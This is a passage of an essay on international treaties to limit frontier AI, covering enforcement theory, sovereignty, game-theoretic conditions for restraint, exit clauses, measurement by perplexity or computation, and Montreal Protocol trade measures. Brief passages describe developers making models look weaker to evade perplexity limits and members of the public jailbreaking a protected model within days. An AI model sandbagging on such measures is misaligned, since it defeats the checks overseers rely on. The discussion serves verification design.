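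Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth, their equivalent of musical difficulty, by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, because a cheat gains more when others are holding back more. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without an agreement. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each need only threaten to abandon cooperation for two periods after a violation. Even a threat to abandon it for ever sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent. The model's assumptions affect the exact figures, but not the finding that deeper cuts require stronger threats.

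The same point applies to good standing. Suppose standing is worth *S* points to a state that would lose it if caught cheating, and that others catch cheats with probability *d*. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a state that secretly races while its partner restrains itself gets 5 points instead of 3, so the threat of losing standing is enough to deter cheating only if *dS* is greater than 2. If the chance of being caught is one half, *S* must exceed 4, which is more than the 3 points a state gets from mutual restraint. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 5 to 10, *S* must exceed 14. Inspection, which Chayes and Chayes would recommend, can raise *d*, but a good reputation doesn't become more valuable just because the temptation to cheat has grown.

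Downs and colleagues find few deep treaties that lack enforcement. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have let their nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol at first required only cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. When cooperation did deepen, enforcement often grew with it. GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, authorized retaliation only once in its history, because a country that lost a case could block the result. The WTO, which covers much more, removed that veto.

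Both sides cite the reduction of oil pollution from tankers as a success. For decades governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and captains ignored the limits because nobody could see the violations. From 1978 new tankers had to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a rule that officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day. These explanations are compatible, since a penalty is much easier to apply when the violation is a missing tank. Likewise, AI negotiators have good reason to prefer limits on chips and data centres, which are easier to check than a duty to develop AI responsibly.

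The managerial side can reasonably reply that shallow treaties can grow deeper. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required no cuts. Two years later its members agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it. Downs and colleagues also concede that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system was the main reason. But Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because a ceiling low enough to prevent dangerous AI would be deep from the start, at least for the United States and China, and gradual deepening takes years, which may be too slow given the pace of AI development.

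### Is this still sovereignty?

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that sovereignty was ever what either side supposes. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, argues that rulers have always compromised the rule against outside authority when it paid them to do so, and that no golden age of independence existed. He sorts the compromises into four kinds:

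- In a convention, a ruler accepts outside scrutiny whatever others do, as with a human rights accord.
- In a contract, a ruler gives something up only on condition that the other parties keep their side.
- In coercion, a stronger state uses threats or unilateral moves to leave a weaker one worse off.
- In imposition, the weaker state has no choice at all.

A declaration that humans must keep control of AI would be a convention, and a mutual cap on computation would be a contract. Krasner uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for the general pattern in which rulers keep professing the norm of independence while breaking it.

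Krasner's history helps Chayes and Chayes by undercutting the idea that a treaty would end an independence that states had always enjoyed. But it also weakens their case, because rulers who drop the norm of non-intervention when it gets in their way may drop the norm of good standing too. Chayes and Chayes can answer that even hypocrites have to give reasons, and that bad reasons do them some harm. Krasner thinks norms have some value, but that power and interest usually win when they conflict with norms.

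Krasner also shows that membership and sovereignty do not always go together. In an earlier article, *Pervasive Not Perverse* (1997), he describes international recognition as a "ticket of admission" that lets a state make treaties and join organizations. But India belonged to the League of Nations while Britain ruled it, and Taiwan governs itself without general recognition. If sovereignty were simply good standing in regimes, colonial India would have had more of it than Taiwan has now, which few people would accept.

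American writers known as sovereigntists, who want to keep power with the country's own constitutional bodies, object for a different reason. Law & Liberty's *Debating Sovereignty* treats the "new sovereignty" as part of an effort to erode American national sovereignty. The essay holds that sovereignty belongs to the American people, who delegate limited powers to their government through the Constitution, and concludes that no treaty should let officials escape those limits. It would therefore require Congress to pass a law before a treaty took effect at home, and give the president the main power to end treaties. On this definition, a seat on an international committee may be useful, but it cannot be sovereignty. Chayes and Chayes appear to win the argument by changing what the word means. *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, a law review article, likewise calls their view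 a "reconceptualization".

The complaint is fair. In the terms used earlier, Chayes and Chayes have moved from legal independence to something closer to control over outcomes. Their factual claim still holds without the word "sovereignty", because a state that stays outside important regimes may still lose influence over things its people care about. But that claim does not yet answer someone who opposes an AI treaty because Americans should make America's laws. Telling them that the country would gain influence abroad may even confirm their suspicion that officials are trading away something that is not theirs.

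Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, takes the thesis further in *Disaggregated Sovereignty* (2004). She defines sovereignty as the capacity to enter international regulatory regimes rather than a right to be left alone, and she divides it among the parts of a government. Financial regulators, judges and police forces already work directly with their foreign counterparts, and she argues that each should hold some sovereignty of its own, along with a duty to obey international law. In AI, this might mean that government scientists in several countries agree on tests for dangerous models without waiting for a treaty.

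Perez, a law professor who used to work for the State Department, had already accused Chayes and Chayes of handing power to experts, which he called "Platonic Guardianship". Slaughter takes the charge seriously and replies that officials in these networks must answer to their own voters for their work abroad as they do for their work at home, which would require more openness and networks of legislators as well. But Perez also thinks the Chayes thesis is weak on conflicts over values, and more openness would not settle those. Some members of the whaling regime accepted a ban on hunting so that stocks could recover and hunting could resume, while others thought killing whales was wrong. Members of an AI regime could divide in the same way between those who saw a ceiling as a pause until the technology was safer and those who never wanted anyone to build superintelligence.

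### Membership and the great powers

The thesis is most plausible for small and medium-sized states, which can do little alone. Krasner considers the United States the clearest of the very few states that have had all the main attributes of sovereignty. Its recent conduct fits poorly with Chayes and Chayes's thesis. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14155 to leave the World Health Organization and Executive Order 14162 to leave the Paris climate agreement. Both withdrawals took effect in January 2026. Executive Order 14199, of 4 February 2025, ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization and treaty to which the country belonged.

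The result was a presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 directing US withdrawal from 66 bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 inside it. They included the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, on 31 December 2026.

The total of 66 makes the retreat look larger than it was. Several of the UN entries were funds, training colleges or coordinating offices, and for these the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed. The list left out the Security Council, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the agencies that set rules for aviation and telecommunications. The government seems to have judged each membership by its benefits, which is closer to Krasner's account than to the idea that good standing is the substance of sovereignty. Chayes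 and Chayes could reply that the harm from leaving, such as lost influence over health and climate rules, will take years to appear. If so, the prospect of that harm did little to deter the leaders who made the decision.

China's entry into the WTO is better evidence for the thesis. China asked to rejoin the GATT in 1986 and negotiated until it became a WTO member on 11 December 2001. Its Protocol of Accession contains terms most members never had to accept. For its first 15 years of membership, other members could disregard Chinese domestic prices when calculating duties on goods sold too cheaply, unless the producers proved that they worked under market conditions. For the first 12 years, they could restrict imports from China alone if those imports surged. China also agreed to regular special reviews of its compliance during its first decade and to abolish taxes on most exports. After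 losing a WTO case in 2014 over its export restrictions on rare earths, which are metals used in electronics, China removed the quotas and duties the following year.

China, a large and proud state, had agreed to unequal rules and outside review in order to belong. But membership brought unusually concrete benefits. China gained more secure access to foreign markets, and the United States stopped voting every year on whether to keep normal trade terms with it. Other members could also retaliate if China ignored a ruling, so the case fits the argument of Downs and colleagues as well. China accounted for only about 4 per cent of the world economy in 2001 and needed the other members more than they needed it. Membership in good standing did not end the disputes over substance either. In 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry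 on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented economy.

China has behaved differently when security was at stake. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, declared the award void and remained a party to the convention.

### What could an AI regime offer the two leaders?

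An AI regime could most easily offer its members a say in its rules. They would decide how to measure computation, when to lower the ceiling as training became more efficient, and which military systems to cover. Membership would not automatically bring a reward like access to world markets, but for China, which asks for an equal say in the rules, a joint role in founding the regime would carry some status. The United States already has plenty of status, and its officials tend to see a seat in such a body as a constraint. The US government might care more about having a say if other countries were going to write rules for American AI products anyway.

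Expulsion, the usual penalty for bad standing, would be nearly useless against the United States or China. The WTO could function without China for years, but an AI regime that expelled either country would lose control of much of the danger it existed to limit. Both governments would know this and could bargain for weaker rules by threatening to leave. Smaller members would not have this leverage, because the regime could manage without any one of them.

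The most valuable thing membership could give either leader, the United States or China, is reliable knowledge of what the other is building. Inspectors could provide that knowledge, along with an early warning if one side began preparing to race. Only the rival can provide or withdraw this benefit. If China barred American inspectors from its data centres, the United States could bar Chinese inspectors the same day, without waiting for other members to judge China's standing.

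## How do conditional commitments protect a state that restrains itself?

The simplest form of reciprocity is a threat to bar the other side's inspectors the day it bars yours. *Reciprocity in international relations*, by the political scientist Robert Keohane (1986), starts from the fact that states have no common government, so whatever makes them cooperate must fit "the principles of sovereignty and self-help". Conditional commitments fit these principles well because no state has to obey another. Each state promises to hold back as long as the others do, and keeps the right to withdraw that restraint if they don't.

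Keohane distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, and each acts according to what the other last did. In diffuse reciprocity, a state does its part for a group and expects to benefit over time, without keeping exact accounts. American trade policy has used both. Until the 1920s, the United States normally offered a third country the tariff cuts it had negotiated with a partner only if that country made equivalent cuts of its own. Under the GATT, each member generally extended its lowest tariffs to all the others.

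Diffuse reciprocity invites free riding, while specific reciprocity leads to quarrels about what counts as equal. The United States and China, for example, might disagree about how many visits to American company data centres are worth one visit to a Chinese military laboratory. Each side may also see the other's retaliation as a new offence. Kenya or Norway could probably join an AI treaty on diffuse terms, since neither would give up much, but the United States and China would want specific terms.

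Some analysts think the United States and China should not bargain yet. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend "parallel" steps, in which neither government makes testing its models or restraining development conditional on the other doing the same. They take as their example the 2024 joint statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each thought this wise whatever the other did, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it. This is sensible advice for safety tests and for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, which benefit a state even if it acts alone. But if the prisoner's dilemma is the right description, parallel steps can't produce a burdensome ceiling on frontier AI, because neither state would restrain itself alone.

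### Joining only if others join

A minimum participation threshold removes the risk of committing first. Suppose a treaty binds A only once B has ratified it. If B stays out, A can still race and gets a payoff of 1, instead of the 0 it would get by restraining itself alone. If B joins and both comply, A gets 3. By signing early, A loses at most some bargaining power.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), as published in the Official Journal of the European Communities, could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications by states or regional organizations that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. It did not require any particular country to ratify, so only a country with more than a third of consumption could have blocked it alone. Parties that joined later had to accept immediately every obligation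 then in force for the founders, which removed one reason to wait. The protocol took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter rule. It cannot enter into force until it is ratified by all 44 states listed in its annex, which were chosen because they had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. India, one of the 44, objected that the rule put pressure on it to join, and never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position, raising the number of listed states that have not ratified to nine. Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty is still not in force.

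The nuclear test ban has been of some use. Only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device from 1999 to 2025, and the treaty's worldwide network of sensors already operates. But the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it is in force, and an AI treaty would need on-site inspections most.

For AI, it would be better for limits to take effect once countries with enough computing power have joined than to wait for every country on a long list. The United States and China would each still have a veto, but they already have one because either can race. A list of forty countries would also give a veto to governments whose absence hardly matters.

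Staged steps protect members after the treaty starts. The Montreal Protocol first froze consumption of the main chemicals at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. A government that cheats on a small early step gains little and puts the larger later ones at risk, while its partners learn something about its reliability before they have given up much. The last cut would apply unless two thirds of the members voting, representing two thirds of members' consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the controls needed the same majority of members but only half the consumption, so relaxing them was slightly harder. AI negotiators could copy this voting rule, though they might not have ten years for the stages.

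### When is the threat to resume racing enough?

Once the treaty is running, each state must decide every year whether to keep to it. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each restrains itself until the other races, then races for ever. Let *d* now be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. At *d* = 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point today, and a point the round after that is worth 0.81. Leaders who care little about the future, or who doubt that the treaty will survive, have a low *d*.

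A state that keeps the bargain gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). So restraint pays at least as well if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's therefore has enough reason to comply, even without a court or goodwill. The threat to race in return is credible because racing is each state's best response to a rival that races. Restraint can therefore last once it begins, but if both states are already racing, neither gains by stopping first, so they still have to negotiate when to begin restraint.

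The calculation assumes that the cheat can always be punished later. With frontier AI that may be false. Suppose that a cheat has a chance *w* of winning outright before anyone detects it, by gaining a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in power so large that it could dominate its rivals lastingly). It then keeps 5 in every later round. Cheating is now worth

5 + *d*[5*w* + (1 − *w*)]/(1 − *d*),

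and restraint holds only if *w* is at most (4*d* − 2)/(4*d*). For *d* = 0.9 this is 1.6/3.6, or 16/36, about 0.44. For *d* = 0.6 it is about 0.17. Patience helps only up to a point: however close *d* comes to 1, restraint fails once *w* is above one half, because a patient cheat also values its permanent victory more.

Slow detection makes both parts of this worse. Suppose cheating goes unnoticed for *n* rounds, with a chance *h* of a decisive win in each. The cheat collects 5 in each of those rounds, and restraint requires [*d*(1 − *h*)]ⁿ to be at least 0.5. If *d* is 0.9 and a secret project can't win outright, restraint survives as long as inspectors find the project within six rounds. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of winning in each round, they have three rounds, and at 20 per cent they have two. Faster AI progress would raise *h*, so inspectors who were quick enough when the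 treaty began might become too slow even if they detected cheating as fast as before.

These figures show when a state can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. They are less reassuring to a state that has kept its word, because its rival may misjudge the odds or get lucky. If the rival cheats and wins, the compliant state's right to resume racing is worthless.

False alarms are a reason for a milder penalty. Suppose inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5 per cent of rounds, and *d* is again 0.9. If each report sets off permanent racing, the value of the treaty to each member falls from 30 points to about 24. If members race for only two rounds before returning to restraint, the value is about 28, and the penalty still deters an ordinary cheat. But even with perfect inspectors, the two-round penalty works only while *w* is below about 0.07, compared with 0.44 for permanent racing.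 A treaty with the milder penalty therefore depends more on nobody being able to win in secret.

### Suspending, leaving and restoring limits

International law already lets a state stop complying with a treaty when another party seriously breaches it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a "material breach", which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then suspend or end all or part of it. In a larger treaty, the other members may do so if they all agree, and a single member may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The lawyers who drafted this last clause had disarmament in mind, and it would fit an AI ceiling just as well. If China secretly trained a system far above the limit, the United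 States could suspend its own obligations without the other members' consent.

Reciprocity works more slowly under treaty law than in mathematical models. A state that invokes a breach must normally notify the other parties and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It must also wait until the breach has happened. In 1992 Hungary ended a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams along the Danube, partly because Czechoslovakia was constructing works to divert the river on its own. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, some months after Hungary's notice, and not when it built the works. An AI treaty that banned only training above the ceiling could likewise leave a member with no legal right to react while a rival fitted out an undeclared data centre.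 Negotiators could avoid this by making concealment and large undeclared stocks of chips breaches in themselves.

Withdrawal clauses cover dangers that come from outside the treaty or that nobody foresaw. Many arms treaties let a member leave, with a few months' notice, if "extraordinary events" related to the subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The state usually judges for itself whether this has happened. The Montreal Protocol instead let most members leave for any reason, but only after four years and with a year's notice. This gives other members more time to adjust. Hathaway would presumably accept either rule, since both preserve the right to take back consent.

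Under automatic return, often called snapback, lifted restrictions come back unless somebody acts to stop them. The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could complain of serious non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. A veto could therefore not block the sanctions' return, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran alone. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, over Russian and Chinese objections that the move was unlawful.

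An AI treaty could raise its training limit for a trial year, after which the old limit would return by default. That would restrict future training runs, but it would not remove a model already trained, and could do little about one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were already on the internet.

### How should a limit end?

A ceiling also needs a rule for when it may be raised. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, presented at a workshop in Seoul, examines the conditions states might set for this. Finke compares the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and reports that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The terms mostly deal with members who want to leave before the treaty's aim has been met.

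The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training computation, while some weaker but still capable AI developers have not. It also assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months and that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Signatories can't switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Downs and colleagues would point out that this is a weak deterrent for such a deep limit.

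Finke judges each condition on four points. Accuracy is how well it tracks whether the danger has really fallen. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. The others are how much sovereignty it preserves and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. Given the assumptions, Finke suggests ranking accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The grades are judgments rather than measurements:

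| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
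| Conditions left for later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

No condition gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, is the most accurate, but states would have to agree on how to judge it. They might appoint a council of experts, whose members could weigh job losses against rogue AI differently from the governments that appointed them. They might instead use a test. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None got through on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that wanted the ceiling to rise would have reason to prefer the first kind of test, because it made the model look safer.

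As a compromise, Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organization would work out conditions for raising it. Members would then have to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI.

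The four-month notice period is better suited to an outsider catching up than to a rivalry between members. In a rivalry, a government that had secretly kept its teams and chips together would have a head start. A longer notice period would give the other member time to rebuild, but it would also hold both back if an outsider really was catching up.

The five-year term raises another difficulty, which Finke partly acknowledges by noting that developers would use the time before expiry to prepare. If both states knew that year five was the last, neither would lose anything by cheating in it. Each would then expect the other to cheat in year five whatever happened, so neither would have a reason to hold back in year four, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments don't reason quite so mechanically, and a good chance of renewal, which is part of *d* in the repeated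 game, would stop cooperation from unravelling. A fixed term is therefore safest if members expect to renew it, which suggests making renewal the default.

### A quantity both sides can see

A conditional promise works only if each side can see whether the condition holds. In late 2026 the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about what to measure. They were discussing limits among companies, but governments would face the same problem and trust each other less.

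*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) opened the exchange on 22 November by proposing perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

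On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statements that it had paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and that cautious developers need shared rules to avoid being left behind. A state that restrains itself alone has the same complaint. The proposal did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or the consequence for breaking the rule.

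Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. Perplexity measures only the earlier stage, pretraining.

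Models can become much more capable with little change in perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the later model was released almost three years afterwards and was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did. Ivanov doubts one can assume the same of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Such a limit might still be worth having, but a state relying on it could not assume that its rival had stopped improving.

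The two companies' figures are not directly comparable either. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024. The model that reads it as ten tokens has a perplexity of 2, while the one that reads it as twenty has a perplexity of about 1.4, although it predicts the passage no better. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this. The companies also use different test texts, so a treaty would need a common text that no developer had seen, since somebody could otherwise train a model to memorize it.

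Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a limit, those that cheated would normally try to make their models look weak. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly harming the abilities they cared about. Davidmanheim agrees this is possible but thinks most other measures are easier to game. Both think a rule on pretraining alone is not enough.

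Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computation, and that seems right for a treaty between rivals. Inspectors can count chips and check power supplies, but to measure perplexity they would have to obtain the raw model and know that no better one existed elsewhere. But computation is a poor guide to ability. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates were usually too high. A cap at that level would have allowed most of them. A cap on individual training runs also would not stop a company from using its computing power to research better methods.

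In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose capping all computation that companies use to make AI more capable. Under their definition of that computation, lowering the cap has to slow progress, and companies must not be able to evade the cap by relabeling work. The definition also has to be simple enough for experts to agree on. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet these tests but would limit safety research. Government lawyers would probably spend a lot of time distinguishing safety research from capabilities work.

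Perplexity might be more useful for adjusting a ceiling than for setting one. If inspectors could see how much computation each developer needed to reach a given loss on a common text, they could measure how fast pretraining was becoming more efficient, and members could lower the cap to match. Gains from reinforcement learning would need separate tests, which are also becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluator METR that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, and promises to give several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such access would be the hardest thing for the United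 States and China to negotiate.

### Vetoes and excuses

Every condition gives somebody the power to decide whether it has been met or to prevent it from being met. The test-ban treaty gave this power openly to the states on its list, since each of them had to ratify before the treaty could take effect. Finke finds subtler cases. If the ceiling could rise only after a period without AI-related incidents, anyone who wanted to keep it in place could arrange an incident. If it could rise only once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could keep everyone else restrained by refusing to join.

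Much depends on what happens if members fail to agree. The Montreal Protocol's last cut would go ahead unless a large majority stopped it, so a few reluctant governments could not block it. Under Finke's plan, the limit lapses after five years unless members agree on new terms or an extension, so either the United States or China could end it by doing nothing. If the limit instead continued until members agreed to end it, each could keep the other restrained indefinitely, and both might then refuse to sign. As a compromise, the limit could continue by default for a year or two at a time, with a right to leave after proper notice.

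A government that already wants to race can use loose conditions as an excuse, either by claiming that extraordinary events have occurred or by accusing its rival of a breach and suspending the treaty in response. Strict procedures help, but governments dispute those too. In 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal, which it had left two years earlier. Most members of the Security Council answered that a country outside the deal could not use its procedures.

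Requiring inspectors to confirm a breach before anyone may respond would prevent some false accusations. It would also bring back the complaint that outsiders decide, and the delay could be fatal if *w* is high. Negotiators could compromise by allowing a proportionate response before the breach is confirmed. A member could, on its own judgment, immediately resume training up to the level it says its rival has reached, but it would have to wait for the inspectors' finding before abandoning the ceiling altogether. This would limit what a member could gain from a false accusation while still letting it respond to a real breach without waiting for the inspectors.

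None of these clauses puts pressure on a state that never joined. If Finke's outsider starts building, the members' only remedy is to leave, giving up the limit to keep pace with that state.

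## Do trade measures against non-parties bring states into a treaty?

Treaty members can also use trade restrictions to make staying outside costly. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires members to restrict trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that have not joined. The most important were CFCs, which were cheap and useful in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and electronics cleaning. Without these restrictions, if only members cut back, chemical companies could move to a non-member country and sell CFCs, or refrigerators that used them, back to members, and non-members would profit from the treaty while undermining it.

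### From the chemical to the refrigerator

The current text, in *Article 4* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), first restricts trade in the chemicals themselves. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties. From 1 January 1993, they also had to ban exports to non-parties.

The original 1987 Montreal Protocol banned only developing members from exporting controlled substances to non-members, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Rich members could still export to them, but from 1993 they had to count those sales as their own consumption. A country that made 1,000 tonnes and sold 100 to a non-member would use up 1,000 tonnes of its allowance instead of 900, so it had a reason to press its customer to join. An amendment agreed in 1990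 extended the export ban to all members.

Members also agreed a list of six kinds of products that contain the chemicals: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastics). From 1993, every member that had not objected to the list had to refuse these goods from non-parties. Members never drew up similar lists for chemicals they added to the treaty later. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban could start, and the main producers had joined by then.

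Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing any, such as flash-frozen food or circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it because some products held traces that a laboratory could find only at great expense, and the cleaned electronics held none. The members dropped the idea because customs officers could not have told which products the ban covered.

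Article 4 also requires members to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. Members must not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals is exempt.

Paragraph 8 lets members trade with a country that hasn't joined as if it belonged, provided that a meeting of the members finds that the country fully complies with the treaty's controls and the country has submitted data to show it. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a 1992 decision for Colombia. Later decisions mostly concern countries that had joined the Protocol but not all its amendments, because Article 4 treats a country as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. In 2005 Belgium, Poland and Portugal needed the exemption because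 they had not yet ratified a 1999 amendment.

CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has looser rules and lets members trade with a non-party that issues permits comparable to the treaty's own. De Anzizu (2023) recounts in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that wildlife dealers soon used non-parties to launder illegal goods. Members responded by accepting permits only from non-parties that had told the CITES secretariat which authorities and scientific bodies were responsible for the permits.

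The Basel Convention on hazardous waste bans trade with non-parties, but an exemption that is easy to use leaves them little reason to join. Members may make separate agreements with non-parties if the standards are no weaker than the convention's. No central body checks those agreements, which de Anzizu regards as a weakness. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but has never ratified it, and it still trades waste with Canada, Mexico and others under such agreements.

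### Did the trade rules bring countries in?

UNEP's *The Implications of Becoming or Not Becoming a Party* (2000) explained to governments still outside the treaty that the restrictions had two official aims, to encourage countries to join and to stop production from moving to non-parties. Some negotiators later said they had mainly wanted to maximize participation, while others said they had wanted to stop industry from migrating and that higher participation was a side effect. The British researcher Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the trade rules, concluded that the rules contributed significantly both to attracting members and to limiting the damage to the ozone layer.

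South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is the best-documented example. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have managed without imports. It expected the costs of switching to be much higher than any aid it would receive. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to buyers in the United States and Europe.

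Electronics cleaned with CFCs contained none, so only a ban on products made with the chemicals could have kept out South Korea's electronics exports. Members abandoned that idea the year after South Korea joined, but the possibility of a ban appears to have been enough to persuade it to join. South Korea also had other reasons, including a ten-year grace period for developing countries and clear signals from multinational companies that CFCs would be phased out.

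Financial aid is the main rival explanation for why developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty had included the import ban since 1987, but the OECD found that few developing countries joined before 1990. That year, members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. India and China, which had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, had made clear that they would not join without adequate aid. The Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members added $80 million for India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2000 the Fund had approved about $1.1 billion for projects in 120 countries.

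Joining was also easy at first. The grace period allowed China's consumption of the main chemicals to rise from 46,600 tons in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994, and India's to nearly triple. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow commitment, at least in its early years.

Another explanation is that giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said substitutes could be on sale within five years if the incentives were right. Many companies then found it easier to do without CFCs than they had predicted. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. A government considering whether to stay outside the treaty could see that its CFC industry had little future either way. With frontier AI, the value of exceeding a ceiling would probably grow over time, so outsiders would have more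 reason to stay out.

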